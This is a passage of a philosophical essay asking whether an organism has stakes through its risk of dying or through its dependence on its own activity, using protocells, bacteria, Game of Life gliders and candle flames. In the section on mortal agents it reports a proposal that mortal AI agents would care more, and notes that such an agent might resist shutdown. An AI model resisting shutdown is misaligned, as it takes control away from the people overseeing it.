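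But the region does not give the probability of death. Suppose food drops from 1.4 to 1.0 while the cell is at 7.57. By the model's equation, the cell takes about 5.3 time units to fall to 1.76, and until then it will recover if food returns to 1.4 and stays there. If food returns at random after an average wait of one time unit, the chance that it returns too late is about 0.5 per cent. If the average wait is ten time units, the chance is about 59 per cent. The cell's state and its tendency to die are the same in both cases, but it is more than a hundred times as likely to die in the second.

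The model also leaves open exactly when the cell dies. Barandiaran and Egbert place death at [A] = 0, but under the equation a cell that runs down approaches zero without reaching it in finite time. Anyone who wants a time of death must choose a threshold, such as the 0.1 that McShaffrey and Beer use in their model of two cells, or count the cell as dead once it can no longer recover. A threshold can mislead. With a threshold of 2, a cell at 1.9 would count as dead although it would recover at [F] = 1.4, and with a threshold of 0.1, a cell at 1.5 would count as alive although it was on its way to death.

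This may explain a disagreement about the model. Barandiaran and Egbert present its boundaries as intrinsic, while Beer and colleagues cite it as an example of extrinsic limits. The tipping point at 1.76 follows from the reactions, and nobody chose it separately. But the model assumes that there is a cell and represents it by a single concentration. For Beer and colleagues, an intrinsic limit requires an individual that emerges from some underlying material and can fall back into it. Barandiaran and Egbert acknowledge that one self-producing reaction may be too little to make a biological individual. The tipping point therefore seems intrinsic to the chemistry, but the model does not show how a cell comes to exist as a separate thing or falls apart.

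### A safe cell that has to keep working

The same model also includes a case that the risk sense leaves out. At [F] = 1.4 and [A] = 7.57, the cell is in no danger, because the model has no random disturbances, the food is constant and small changes in [A] correct themselves. Barandiaran and Egbert write that in the viable region "there is nothing that the system has to do", meaning that the cell does not have to swim anywhere or otherwise change its surroundings.

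The cell is chemically very active. The forward reaction adds A at a rate of about 40 per time unit, more than five times the concentration in the cell. The backward reaction removes about 33 and breakdown removes the other 7.6, so the total does not change.

Suppose an experimenter switches off the forward reaction and leaves the food level unchanged. The equation becomes d[A]/dt = −0.075[A]³ − [A], and [A] falls from 7.57 to 1.76 in ½ ln(7.57/1.76), or about 0.73 time units. If the experimenter switches the reaction back on before then, the cell recovers. If she waits any longer, the cell keeps running down even after the reaction resumes, and only raising the food level could save it.

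The experiment is slightly artificial, because a catalyst speeds up a reaction in both directions, so disabling it would stop the backward reaction as well. Only the breakdown would then remain, and the fall would take twice as long, about 1.46 time units, but the cell would still pass the tipping point.

Nothing in the model would switch the reaction off, so the result does not count towards the cell's risk of dying. It shows only what would happen without the reaction. Barandiaran and Egbert come close to making this point when they note that a state which looks viable at one level of description may be precarious at a lower level, and that a viable region may appear only because we take the working of the lower levels for granted. In their model, the forward reaction is one of the things we take for granted.

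### Mortal agents

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, apply similar ideas to artificial agents. They use the terms of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. The agent has sensors, actuators and a policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. In a terminal state none of these works, so the agent can do nothing to leave it. When an agent reaches a terminal state in a simulation, the program usually just ends the round and resets the agent for the next. Christov-Moore and colleagues, however, count a state as terminal only if the agent cannot go on from it in its own world and no reset brings it back, and an agent is mortal if it has to contend with such states.

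In a table of terms, they define a terminal state as one from which no other state is reachable, whatever the agent does. This definition is too broad by itself, because the healthy cell at 7.57 also fits it if we describe the protocell only by [A] and [F] and keep its food constant. The definition therefore also needs to require that the agent's sensors, policy and actuators have stopped working.

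An agent is mortal in this sense as long as it could reach a terminal state, even if it almost certainly never will. Christov-Moore and colleagues use a separate term, "health", to describe how much danger the agent is actually in. They define integrity as an agent's ability to avoid terminal states, which it has lost once it is bound to end up in one. Its health is the likelihood that it will keep its integrity over some period, so a mortal agent can be in excellent health. This likelihood is very close to the chance of surviving to time t, except that an agent can lose its integrity some time before it ends.

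They also write that a mortal agent drifts towards terminal states unless it acts to prevent this. But an agent can have terminal states without drifting towards them. A robot on a flat roof might break beyond repair if it drove over the edge, but it does not drift towards the edge when it stands still. Drift is closer to the dependence sense of precariousness, because it concerns what would happen if the agent's own activity stopped.

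Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that mortality could make artificial agents more capable and more caring. An agent that has to avoid terminal states for a long time benefits from keeping its options open. They measure this by empowerment, roughly how much influence the agent's actions have over what happens later, which is zero in a terminal state. To keep its empowerment high, the agent would have to learn how its surroundings work in a way that carries over to new situations. It would also have a reason to protect other agents whose help gives it more options, and to avoid gambles it cannot undo. Christov-Moore and colleagues think this would make such agents easier to trust, although they acknowledge that an agent with a drive to preserve itself might resist being shut down.

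The argument makes the link between empowerment and safety look closer than it is. A protocell that cannot swim has no choice of actions, but with constant food it stays at 7.57 indefinitely. Christov-Moore and colleagues claim only that more empowerment goes with more integrity on average, which allows for such exceptions. But whether this holds even on average presumably depends on the environment and the available options.

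The evidence they cite for care is mixed. In one simulation, an agent with a drive to keep its future varied gave up some of its own freedom so that a "pet" could move about more, when the researchers included the pet's states among those whose variety counted. In another study, two agents each had to keep their internal condition stable to survive. Being mortal and able to observe its partner's condition was not enough to make an agent help. It helped only when its own drive also responded to its partner's departures from a stable condition.

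## Can a system have one without the other?

To compare the two senses of precariousness in one system, we can put a number on each. We first fix the surroundings, a period and what counts as the system's end. Let P be the chance that the system survives the period with its own activity in place. Let Q be the chance that it survives if someone removes that activity and leaves everything else unchanged. Risk and dependence are then

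R = 1 − P and D = P − Q.

Suppose that 95 out of 100 bacteria survive a week in a flask, but only 5 would survive if a biochemist blocked their metabolism. Their risk of ending that week (R) is 5 per cent. Their dependence on their own activity (D), measured as the drop in survival when metabolism is blocked, is 90 percentage points. These measures serve only to compare the two senses of precariousness and are not standard.

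Since Q cannot be less than zero, D cannot be greater than P, which is 1 − R. The greatest possible dependence, D = 1, therefore requires no risk. Of the bacteria in the flask, 5 die despite their activity, 90 survive only because of it, and 5 would survive anyway. If more died despite their activity, it could save fewer.

This limit arises partly because D is calculated by subtraction. We could instead measure dependence by D/P, the share of the system's survival that is due to its activity, which is about 95 per cent in the flask. This share can be 100 per cent even if nearly all the bacteria die, as long as none would survive without their activity. Complete dependence is therefore compatible with zero risk on either measure, but requires it only if we use D.

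Whether a system depends on its own activity also varies with which activity we remove, such as a bacterium's swimming or its metabolism. We count a system as surviving a block on its activity if it could carry on by itself once the block was lifted.

### Stopping activity and scrambling information

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, make a similar comparison, but they remove information instead of activity. A system has information about its surroundings, in the statistical sense, whenever its state is correlated with them. Kolchinsky and Wolpert count these correlations as meaningful to the system only if it needs them to go on existing. They scramble the correlations, see how much less viable the system is after a chosen time, and call this loss the viability value of information.

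One of their examples is a bird that has hidden food in a forest and remembers where. If we move such birds to random forests, their memories no longer match the hiding places, and more of them die within a year. Swapping rocks between fields makes almost no difference to how many crumble in a year. Moving a hurricane also makes little difference to whether it survives the next hour, provided that the new ocean is warm and the air above it cool.

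Kolchinsky and Wolpert can also scramble only some of the information. Suppose a system has 1,001 bits of information about its surroundings. One bit specifies which of two places holds food, and the other 1,000 don't affect the system's survival. They look for the intervention that destroys the most information without lowering viability. This intervention leaves only the bit about food, which is the system's meaningful, or "semantic", information.

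They mainly measure viability by how low the system's entropy is, that is, how narrowly its likely states are concentrated. This measure applies to any physical system, but they admit that a system can have low entropy while unable to maintain itself. They also consider using the probability that the system is in a state in which it can maintain itself, although nobody can list all such states even for an *E. coli* bacterium. With this second measure, the value of information is a difference between two chances of survival, as D is.

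The two methods can still give different results. Scrambling what a bacterium senses about evenly mixed broth does not harm it, because there is no better place to swim to, but blocking its metabolism would eventually kill it. Its information about the broth therefore has almost no viability value, while its D is high.

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the method to a simulated forager. The forager moves at a constant speed, burns fuel at a constant rate and dies when its tank is empty. It turns towards a resource when it detects one. Sowinski and colleagues added errors to the direction of these turns and ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 200 error levels. Small errors had little effect on the forager's expected lifetime, presumably because it still passed close enough to collect the resource.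 Above a critical error level, its expected lifetime dropped sharply. *The Physics of Life* (2025) treats this threshold as one of the main insights from the model, because reducing the error further below it adds precision that carries no meaning for the forager.

The forager also shows that a system can depend on its own activity while being at little risk of ending. If it moves fast enough to collect more fuel than it burns, on average, Sowinski and colleagues call it "effectively immortal", and its R is close to zero. But if it stopped collecting, it would die once its tank was empty, so its D is close to 1 over any period longer than the tank would last. If the supply of resources halves, the forager has to move twice as fast to stay safe, so a drop in supply can put it in danger even if the forager itself hasn't changed.

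### Four combinations

Risk and dependence can each be high or low, and all four combinations occur.

| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| **High dependence** | a thriving bacterium | a starving bacterium |
| **Low dependence** | a stone in a cellar | a vase near the edge of a shelf |

The thriving bacterium is the one in the technician's flask. It will soon divide, so we count it as surviving as long as it has living descendants. Its R is low. Over a very short period its D is low too, because a cell takes time to run down and might recover from a brief interruption of its metabolism. Over a period long enough that a cell with no metabolism could no longer recover, D is close to 1, but R is hardly any higher because the flask is safe.

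Starvation leaves less room for this. In *Slower growth of Escherichia coli leads to longer survival in carbon starvation*, Biselli, Schink and Gerland (2020) grew *E. coli*, removed all its carbon sources and counted how many cells could still form colonies. In one set of experiments, the cells died at rates of 0.25 to 0.59 per day, depending mainly on how fast they had grown beforehand. R for one day is therefore 22 to 45 per cent, so D can be at most 55 to 78 per cent, and it is lower if some cells would survive the day without any maintenance. Biselli and colleagues write that bacteria in their active form need continuous maintenance to stay alive, so D is probably substantial, at least over a day or two.

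Over a week, the same death rates give an R of 83 to 98 per cent, so D can be no more than 17 per cent. Even with so low a D, a starving cell may depend heavily on its activity. The few cells still alive after a week may all have survived because of maintenance, in which case the share D/P is 100 per cent. For a system in great danger, D/P is therefore a better measure of dependence than D.

Biselli and colleagues also show how risk can fall while the need for activity remains. They gave starving cells enough glycerol, a carbon source, to stay alive but not to grow. In one experiment, about 0.33 femtomoles per cell held off death for about a day, after which the cells died at the same rate as cells that had received none. During that day their risk was low, but they were using the glycerol for the same maintenance they had needed all along.

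The vase's R may be high, but its D is zero because it has no activity to remove. The bonds between its molecules hold it together, but they don't count as activity, because they don't use up energy and nothing in the vase renews them. Removing them would destroy the vase rather than stop something it does.

Over a year, R and D are both close to zero for the stone in a cellar, and much the same is true of a bacterial spore beside it. Biselli and colleagues mention spores that can survive for thousands of years, and *Analysis of proteome adaptation reveals a key role of the bacterial envelope* notes that spore-forming bacteria can reduce their active processes to a minimum and remain viable. So a low D does not show that something is lifeless.

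### A flame and a ventilator

A candle flame is harder to classify. *The Whole Person. Towards a Naturalism of Minds and Persons* presents the theorist Mark Bickhard's view that the flame is a process that maintains itself. Its heat keeps it hot enough to burn, vaporises the wax, and makes the air circulate, which brings in fresh oxygen and carries away waste.

If we count burning as the flame's activity, removing that activity removes the flame, so D is high by definition. It is more informative to remove only the heat that the flame supplies to itself. If someone chills the wick, the flame goes out and does not return when the chilling stops. In a furnace hot enough to ignite wax vapour, the vapour would burn without the flame's own heat. So in an ordinary room, the flame has a high D because it depends on its own heat. On a still evening with plenty of wax left, it also has a low R, the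 same combination as the thriving bacterium. Anyone who thinks that the bacterium has something at stake and the flame does not will have to find a difference other than D and R.

For a patient on a ventilator, it is hard to decide which activity to remove. If the patient cannot breathe unaided, D is zero for breathing, because the machine would work the same way without any effort from the patient. But D is still high for metabolism, because the patient's cells have to use the oxygen the ventilator delivers.

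A power cut could kill the patient within minutes, but it would be a change in the surroundings, so the chance of one counts towards R. The patient depends on the ventilator, but its pumping is not the patient's own activity. If we treated the patient and the ventilator as one system, the pumping would be part of that system's own activity, and D for breathing would be high. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's results also depend on where one draws the line between a system and its environment.

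### A glider in empty and crowded surroundings

In the Game of Life, we can calculate both numbers exactly in at least one case. All the squares change together in steps. An unlit square lights up if exactly three of its eight neighbours are lit, and a lit square stays lit only if two or three are. Gardner (1970) pointed out in *The Game of Life, Part I* that a lone lit square or a pair therefore vanishes at the next step. A glider has five lit squares, alternates between two shapes, and moves one square diagonally every four steps.

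On an otherwise empty grid, a glider always survives, so R = 0. To find D, we have to remove its activity by stopping it from rebuilding itself while its squares can still go out. Freezing the whole grid would instead preserve the glider forever. Suppose we prevent any new squares from lighting up for one step. The glider loses two of its five squares and gains none. When the game then continues normally, the remaining three squares either turn into a motionless block of four or shrink to a pair and vanish, depending on which shape the glider had. The glider never re-forms, so Q = 0 and D = 1. It therefore has the greatest possible dependence on its own activity and no risk of ending.

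The result is very different in crowded surroundings. If all the arrangements that Beer and colleagues counted were equally likely, the glider would survive the next step only about 0.13 per cent of the time. R would then be about 99.87 per cent for a single step, and D could be at most about 0.13 per cent.

The glider has the same organisation on an empty grid and in a crowd. Beer and colleagues describe it as a network of 352 processes connected by 5,912 links, where each process keeps a square as it is or switches it on or off. Processes at the glider's edge can depend on squares outside it, but the network doesn't specify the state of those squares, so the same network applies in both settings. D falls from 1 to almost nothing in the crowd because there is so little survival for the glider's activity to account for, not because the glider has become better at lasting without it.

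The figure of 0.13 per cent applies to an extremely crowded grid, because treating all arrangements as equally likely gives each surrounding square a 50 per cent chance of being lit. The patch that Beer and colleagues used has 78 squares, and the glider and its unlit edge take up 22 of them. If each of the other 56 had only a 2.9 per cent chance of being lit, all of them would be unlit about 19 per cent of the time, and the glider would survive at least that often.

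That density is realistic for the game. In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, Beer filled grids of 100 by 100 squares at random and followed them for thousands of steps. The proportion of lit squares eventually settled at about 2.9 per cent over a wide range of starting densities. Random filling produces the most gliders when about 23 per cent of the squares are lit, but even then Beer's formula gives only about one glider per grid, and nearly all of these are destroyed at the first step.

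New gliders then form from other patterns, and their number peaks after about 60 steps. In most grids it then falls slowly to zero. Gliders persist indefinitely only in two narrow ranges of starting density, near the lowest and highest densities that produce any gliders. Beer concludes that gliders need moderately crowded surroundings to form but fairly sparse ones to last. So a glider's risk of ending depends on how crowded its grid is, even though every glider has to rebuild itself at each step.

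Researchers have also interfered with activity in neural cellular automata, more complicated automata in which a trained network determines how each square changes. These can grow a shape and maintain it by continual small updates. *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* reports that the shape recovered less well from damage when researchers suppressed such updates. This is good evidence that the activity protects the shape against disturbances, but it does not show that an undamaged shape would fall apart without it.

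### The long run

One objection is that the two senses stop being distinct over a long enough time. Every material system ends eventually, so everything is at risk, and if a system has to work to keep going, its work must fail at some point. The glider is an exception only because the Game of Life is unrealistic. Beer himself notes that in a more realistic physics such systems would need a flow of energy and material.

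The two senses remain distinct even though everything is at risk in the long run. Suppose a cell has a constant hazard of 0.01 per day with its metabolism running and 1 per day without it. Over five days, R is about 5 per cent and D about 94 per cent. Over a year, R is 97 per cent and D less than 3 per cent. As the period grows, R approaches 100 per cent for every system that must eventually end, and D approaches zero because hardly anything survives with or without its activity. Over a long enough period, neither number distinguishes a cell from a stone. The share of survival due to activity still does, because it approaches 100 per cent for the cell and remains zero for the stone.

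The objection is more careful without the claim about the long run. Any real system that depends on its own activity could fail to keep it up, so dependence always brings some risk, even today. This is probably right, but the risk can be large or small. A well-supplied bacterium and a starving one both have to keep their metabolism going, but the starving one is far more likely to die this week. Enactivists who say that the possibility of failure is enough for precariousness are therefore relying on dependence, not on a real chance of ending.

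There is also a reason not to choose a very long period. Enactivists claim that a system has something at stake now. Sugar is good for a bacterium today, whatever happens to the bacterium in a thousand years. Nave similarly attributes a goal to systems that actively seek energy to rebuild parts which would "irretrievably disintegrate without such activity". This claim is about what a system is doing and what would happen if it stopped, not about whether it will eventually end, which is also true of stones.

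A suitable period is one over which the system's activity can make a difference. Kolchinsky and Wolpert give similar advice about information, and for human beings they suggest a period between about 100 milliseconds, the fastest reaction time, and about 100 years. We still have some choice within such a range, and, as with the starving bacteria, that choice can change how high D is. Even so, dependence and risk are different things, since over a week the thriving bacterium depends heavily on its own activity but is at very little risk of ending.

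## Which of the two gives a system something at stake?

A stone lasts without doing anything unless something breaks it, but an organism has to keep replacing its own material. Hans Jonas thought that value entered the world with this difference. In a passage that Barandiaran and Egbert quote, he writes that an organism lasts through something that "has to be done in order to stay on at all", rather than by inertia. Because the organism's existence depends on doing this, Jonas concludes that existing is its goal.

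This sounds like an argument from dependence, but Jonas also describes every living thing as threatened with non-existence. Enactivists have adopted both ideas.

### The case for dependence

Jonas's argument reached enactive theory mainly through a paper by Andreas Weber and Varela. Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, note that since Kant it has been customary to treat purpose in organisms as something the observer adds, so that a heart only behaves as if it were there to pump blood. They hold that purpose is a real biological feature. It arises, in their view, from the process by which a living thing establishes its own identity. If we add Thompson's example of the bacterium and its sucrose, the argument has four steps:

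1. An organism continues to exist only as long as it keeps up certain activities.
2. The organism's own organisation determines what these activities are and what they require.
3. If a system exists only by keeping up its own activity, whatever supports that activity is good for the system and whatever hinders it is bad for the system.
4. Therefore things can go well or badly for the organism itself.

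The first premise is just the dependence sense of precariousness. The second separates organisms from ordinary tools. Barandiaran and Egbert point out that the same physical object can be broken for one purpose and fine for another, because the people who use it set the standard. But whether a bacterium is short of sugar doesn't depend on what anyone wants from it.

Many philosophers of biology would take the standard from evolution instead. Barandiaran and Egbert attribute to Ruth Millikan the view that a heart that does not pump is defective because natural selection favoured hearts that pumped. This standard depends on a population's history, so an individual could be subject to it without being precarious in either sense. Barandiaran and Egbert reverse the order of explanation. They think selection favoured the trait because it was already doing something for the organisms that had it.

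The argument depends most on the third premise. David Hume doubted that we could infer how things ought to be from any description of how they are, and "this bacterium runs on sugar" is a description. Barandiaran and Egbert answer with an idea from Kant, that the norms for a thing come from whatever makes the thing possible. If everyone lied all the time, nobody could communicate, so truthfulness is a norm of communication. Likewise, taking in sugar would be a norm for the bacterium because the bacterium couldn't exist without it.

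Everything that lasts depends on certain conditions. A soufflé stays risen only while the air inside it is hot, but we don't conclude that heat is good for the soufflé. An enactivist has to say that a bacterium is different because it meets its conditions by its own activity, whereas the cook and the oven meet the soufflé's. The bacterium does differ in this way, but it is still unclear why meeting a condition itself should make that condition good for the bacterium.

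Jonas's followers answer partly from experience. We know from our own case that our existence matters to us. Like every other organism, we have to keep ourselves going, so this need may be what makes existence matter. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, call this the "existentialist attitude" and contrast it with the way scientists treat rivers and lightning, which have no purposes. The inference has some value, but it generalises from a single species, and humans have much besides metabolism that could explain why things matter to them.

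Still, the dependence view is right about a large class of cases, animals that are safe and well cared for. A cat asleep in a warm house with a full bowl of food is in almost no danger over the next hour, but it still needs oxygen and water, and breathing benefits it throughout that hour. People who feed a healthy pet likewise assume that the food benefits it even when it is not close to starving. If stakes came from danger, the animals we look after best would have the least at stake.

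### The case for risk

The rival argument starts from what it takes for something to be a standard. Barandiaran and Egbert observe that we might describe a bacterium as failing to swim towards sugar, but that it makes little sense to say that a planet has failed to follow its orbit. The planet moves as physical law dictates, and nothing it could do would count as a mistake. One could argue from this as follows:

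1. A system has something at stake only if there is a standard by which things can go well or badly for it.
2. A standard that the system could never fail to meet is not a standard.
3. The basic standard for a living thing is to stay alive, and it fails to meet this standard only by dying.
4. Therefore a living thing has something at stake only if it can die.

Jonas would accept this conclusion. In "The Burden and Blessing of Mortality," he suggests that value may have entered an otherwise indifferent universe only through mortality, because a being can affirm its own existence only if it faces the possibility of not existing.

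The conclusion is weaker than the risk view, however, because it requires only that the organism can die, not that it has a real chance of dying soon. A defender of the risk view has to add that remote possibilities of death do not count.

In the everyday sense of "stake", the odds of losing a bet affect how much a gambler should worry but not how much is at stake, as long as losing is possible. A gambler who bets on a certainty has nothing at stake, which seems to support this addition. But a gambler who puts £100 on a strong favourite has staked as much as one who puts £100 on an outsider. If the favourite has a 1 per cent chance of losing and the outsider a 50 per cent chance, the expected losses are £1 and £50, but either gambler would lose the full £100 if the bet failed.

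For organisms too, such as bacteria, how bad it would be to die is a separate question from how likely they are to die. Danger gives an animal, or whoever cares for it, a more urgent reason to act, but that does not mean danger is the reason death would be a loss.

The risk view also makes what a system has at stake depend on facts that seem irrelevant to it. If a technician buys a more reliable thermostat for a flask of bacteria, the bacteria become safer, so on the risk view they have less at stake. With a good enough thermostat, they would have almost nothing at stake. It would then no longer matter to them whether the flask stayed warm, which is strange because the warmth keeps them safe.

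### Froese on mortality

Froese's essay on why life is precious is the place to look for a defence of the risk view, because mortality is central to his theory of meaning. He could be claiming that death must be likely, that it must be possible, or that it would have to follow if the organism stopped being active.

Froese's account of mortality does not require death to be likely. *La vida es preciosa por ser precaria* (Froese, 2017), the Spanish version of the essay, discusses single-celled organisms that do not age and will live for as long as conditions stay favourable. People sometimes call them immortal, but Froese considers them mortal in the sense that interests him, because they stay alive by actively avoiding disintegration and would die if outside conditions stopped being viable for them. Near the end, he says much the same about human bodies, arguing that a body that stopped ageing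 and never fell ill would still be mortal.

Froese's first ground is dependence, which he also uses to explain why life matters to an organism that has to "actively adapt, rather than to passively disintegrate". The second is the possibility that the organism would die in other surroundings, with no estimate of how probable those surroundings are. This possibility alone would not distinguish a cell from a soufflé, which would also collapse if conditions changed. So Froese's argument seems to need both grounds, but to rely more on dependence.

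Froese's remark that even the simplest organisms must struggle at every moment to delay their death is best read as describing their dependence on their own activity, although it makes them sound as if they were always in danger. An ageless cell in ideal conditions is delaying its death in the sense that it would die if it stopped working, however safe it is. Froese also says that the relation between life and death is not causal. If death had to threaten an organism to produce meaning, we would expect organisms in more dangerous places to find more meaning in their surroundings, and he doesn't claim that.

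He quotes a sentence in which Weber and Varela go further, arguing that matter does not naturally stay in the form of a living body, so death is always possible and eventually certain. The certainty adds little, because erosion will eventually destroy a stone too. Their reason is more useful, because it implies that something has to maintain the body's form.

Froese also requires that death be irrevocable. He does this to exclude simulated agents, which someone could run again in exactly the same form after they disintegrated. This condition concerns what counts as an ending, so it is separate from both dependence and risk.

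Two of his remarks about human beings are separate from the argument about organisms in general. He speculates that a person with no real sense of finitude would eventually face serious existential problems, and he follows Jonas in thinking that knowing our time is limited can make us use it better. Both may be true, but they concern the effects of knowing that one will die, and bacteria don't have that knowledge.

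### An organism that never fails

A hypothetical organism has to rebuild its membrane continually and would fall apart within an hour if it stopped. It never stops, its pond supplies everything it needs, and nothing there ever harms it. Measured over a day, as before, its dependence D is 1 and its risk R is 0.

On the dependence view, this organism has as much at stake as any other, while on the risk view it has nothing at stake. A twin in the next pond faces a 10 per cent chance each day that a lethal poison will seep in, but both organisms use the same sugar to make the same repairs. It is hard to believe that sugar is good for the twin but makes no difference to the first organism when it does the same job in both.

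Perhaps, though, the first organism never fails only because it has been lucky in its pond. Then it could still fail, and the argument that a standard must allow for failure does not apply to it. Or perhaps the laws of its world guarantee that the repairs will go on, which makes failure impossible. Then the question of what would happen if it stopped is about something that cannot occur.

In Barandiaran and Egbert's protocell model, nothing ever switches off the reaction that sustains the cell, but a defender of the dependence view can still use the equation to work out what would happen if something did. But the same reasoning applies to the Earth. It would fall into the Sun if it lost its orbital speed, yet hardly anyone thinks that orbiting is good for it. The defender can reply that an orbit needs no upkeep, because the Earth keeps moving by inertia, which Jonas contrasted with life.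 This reply seems right, but the dependence view then needs a fairly demanding idea of activity, on which a system has to use energy to counteract its own decay.

The argument for risk also has a gap, because it assumes that a living thing can fail only by dying. Suppose the sugar in the safe pond runs low every winter, and the organism shrinks to half its size and recovers in spring, without ever coming near death. A biologist would probably say that it does badly in winter. If so, an organism can fall short of a standard without any risk of ending, and the argument's second premise does not require mortality. Enactivists cannot easily use this point, because they derive the standard from survival. They would have to explain why shrinking is bad for the organism even though it never brings the organism closer to death.

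### A doomed object that does nothing

An icicle hanging from a gutter on a warm morning will melt by noon. Its risk of ending that day (R) is 1, and its dependence on its own activity (D) is 0, because it does nothing to stay frozen. If a high risk of ending were enough to give a system something at stake, the icicle would have more at stake than a healthy cat. This is a clear counterexample to the claim that risk is sufficient, but risk might still be necessary. The icicle also lacks so many of a cat's other features that we can't tell from this comparison which of them matters.

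A better test changes one thing at a time in the same organism. Suppose a technician decides at lunchtime to sterilise a flask of bacteria that evening. The decision changes only the risk to the bacteria, which are now very likely to die within the day. That afternoon they take in sugar and repair themselves exactly as they did in the morning, and the sugar seems to do them just as much good.

Changing only the dependence requires a less realistic example. Suppose that a bacterium's molecules stopped wearing out and its membrane held together without repair. It would still swim towards sugar and burn it, but would last just as long without sugar. Suppose also that heat could still destroy it, and that it lives somewhere hot enough to keep its overall risk of ending unchanged. Sugar no longer seems good for this bacterium, or at least the original reason for calling it good is gone. The decision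 to sterilise the flask changed the risk far more, but did not have this effect on the value of sugar.

Heat is harder to judge because it could still destroy the durable bacterium. If the bacterium swam away from hot water, some people would say that it was avoiding something bad for it. Dependence explains why organisms have needs, but it is less clear that a system must have needs to be harmed.

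### Dependence with a possibility of failure

The position that fits most of these cases combines a strong condition with a weak one. A system has stakes if it depends on its own activity and could fail to keep that activity up, however improbable the failure. This is close to what Froese's argument requires, and it treats the size of the risk as irrelevant. The three views give different answers about whether the following have something at stake:

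| | Dependence alone | Risk alone | Dependence and possible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A thriving bacterium in a safe flask** | yes | hardly anything | yes |
| **An organism that could fail but never does** | yes | no | yes |
| **An organism that cannot fail** | yes | no | no |
| **An icicle in the sun** | no | yes | no |

Someone who thinks dependence is enough can object that also requiring a real risk of ending makes no practical difference. Every real process that needs upkeep can break down, so the two views disagree only about imaginary organisms and about patterns such as a glider on an empty grid. A supporter of the combined position can accept this. They include the risk condition to answer the point about standards, and it would be odd to reject it because it is easy to meet.

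A defender of risk can ask why an organism should have nothing at stake if it has no chance of failing, but its whole existence at stake if the chance is one in a trillion. Such a sharp difference looks arbitrary. The gambler's £100 bet suggests an answer. As the chance of losing falls towards zero, the expected loss, which guides decisions, also falls smoothly towards zero, but the amount the gambler would lose stays at £100 until losing becomes impossible.

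The defender of risk is right that the probability of death matters a great deal when we are deciding which of two animals to rescue, or how much to spend on protecting them. In ordinary speech, "there's a lot at stake" often means that a serious loss is both possible and fairly likely. That use of the phrase is fine, but it presupposes that the loss would be bad for someone, and dependence is supposed to explain why it would be bad.

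### Candles, whirlpools and soufflés

So far the comparison favours dependence over risk as the source of stakes. It does not show that dependence is enough, even with the possibility of failure added. The candle flame is a good reason for doubt, because it also keeps itself going.

Villalobos and Ward use the flame against an older enactive argument meant to derive purpose from closure. In the version they examine, an organism's movements affect what it senses, and what it senses affects how it moves. This loop responds to some features of the surroundings and not to others. For instance, sucrose affects how a bacterium swims, while many other molecules do not. Thompson concludes that the bacterium's surroundings have a "surplus of significance" that their chemistry alone would not give them.

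Villalobos and Ward accept that sensing and moving form a loop, but deny that this shows the organism has a purpose. They argue that a circle has no beginning, end or direction, so nothing in the loop shows that the organism is directed at its environment any more than the environment is directed at the organism. We see the bacterium as aiming at the sugar because we observe the loop from the part we call the bacterium's environment. They add that Maturana, who developed the idea of the closed loop before Varela used it, drew no conclusions about purpose from it.

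Selectivity alone does not give a system purpose either. A flame reacts with oxygen but not with argon. The water in a mug absorbs material from the tea leaves but not from the bag, and a chair cushion responds to a sitter's weight but not to the colour of his hair. None of these things has a perspective on its surroundings. Closure and selectivity may give rise to purpose when they occur together, but Villalobos and Ward think enactivists need to explain why, given that neither does so alone.

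An enactivist could answer that precariousness supplies the missing direction. A circular process has no privileged point, but it can either continue or stop, and if the system exists only while the process continues, these two outcomes are not equivalent. This improves on the argument from closure, but it doesn't rule out the flame, which also exists only while it burns. If an asymmetry between continuing and stopping were enough to give a system something at stake, oxygen would be good for a candle flame.

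Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023) raise a similar problem in *Glamour muscles*, when discussing what it means for a machine to be embodied. They think the risk of annihilation is important to living intelligence, but that "mere susceptibility to dissolution" is not enough, since whirlpools, soufflés and vulcanised rubber all deteriorate too.

Of their examples, the flame most threatens the dependence view. Rubber and soufflés deteriorate without doing anything to prevent it, so they count only against the view that risk is enough. A whirlpool is active, but it may depend on its own activity less than a flame does. If someone uses an oar to break up a whirlpool below a rock, it soon forms again because the river drives it, whereas a flame that someone has blown out does not relight.

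Nave's requirement that a system rebuild its own structure would exclude a flame, which consumes its wick and wax and replaces neither. A flame is therefore a less complete case of self-maintenance than a cell. But it is not obvious why replacing more parts should create value if replacing fewer creates none. If a candle could grow its own wick, we might well find that remarkable without thinking that the candle now had something at stake.

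Beaulieu and Kriegman propose a different addition. They write that the possibility of annihilation means nothing unless a system has reasons to prevent the disintegration of what it values. This excludes flames and soufflés, but it conflicts with the enactivist use of precariousness to explain how anything comes to have value for an organism. If a system must already value something before its precariousness counts, precariousness cannot be the explanation. The proposal also seems to exclude bacteria, which act in ways that keep them alive but presumably don't act for reasons.

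### Norms that only forbid

Even if precariousness gives an organism a standard, that standard may be very minimal. Barrett argues in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory* that the norms enactivists derive from survival are purely proscriptive: they only forbid. An organism must stay within the limits of its viability, but all states that keep it there are equally good. On this account, even an apparently positive instruction like "take in sugar" amounts to "do not run out of sugar".

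Much of what we value does not fit this pattern. Barrett doubts that the value of mere persistence can be scaled up to explain creativity and enjoyment, and he finds the same difficulty with growth and innovation. When an organism in trouble reorganises itself and ends up better equipped than before, the theory implies that the improvement was luck, because the organism was only trying to get back within its limits.

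Barrett traces the problem to the history of enactivism. *The Embodied Mind*, the book by Varela, Thompson and Rosch that founded the approach, rejected the idea that evolution pushes organisms towards an optimum and replaced it with the weaker requirement that they remain viable. Weber and Varela later seem to go further, interpreting self-maintenance as a kind of self-affirmation. Barrett thinks their paper is ambiguous on this point, and he questions whether precariousness can justify valuing oneself positively. Enactivists cannot simply add positive norms from outside, because an autonomous system is supposed to be the source of its own norms.

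The objection is strongest against the risk view. If stakes come from danger, a completely safe animal has nothing at stake, and nothing it does can be good for it. On the dependence view, a safe animal still benefits from food and rest, but the view does not rank ways of living that all meet the animal's needs. A well-fed young otter that plays in a stream may be as likely to survive as one that lies on the bank, and neither view explains why playing might be better for the otter.

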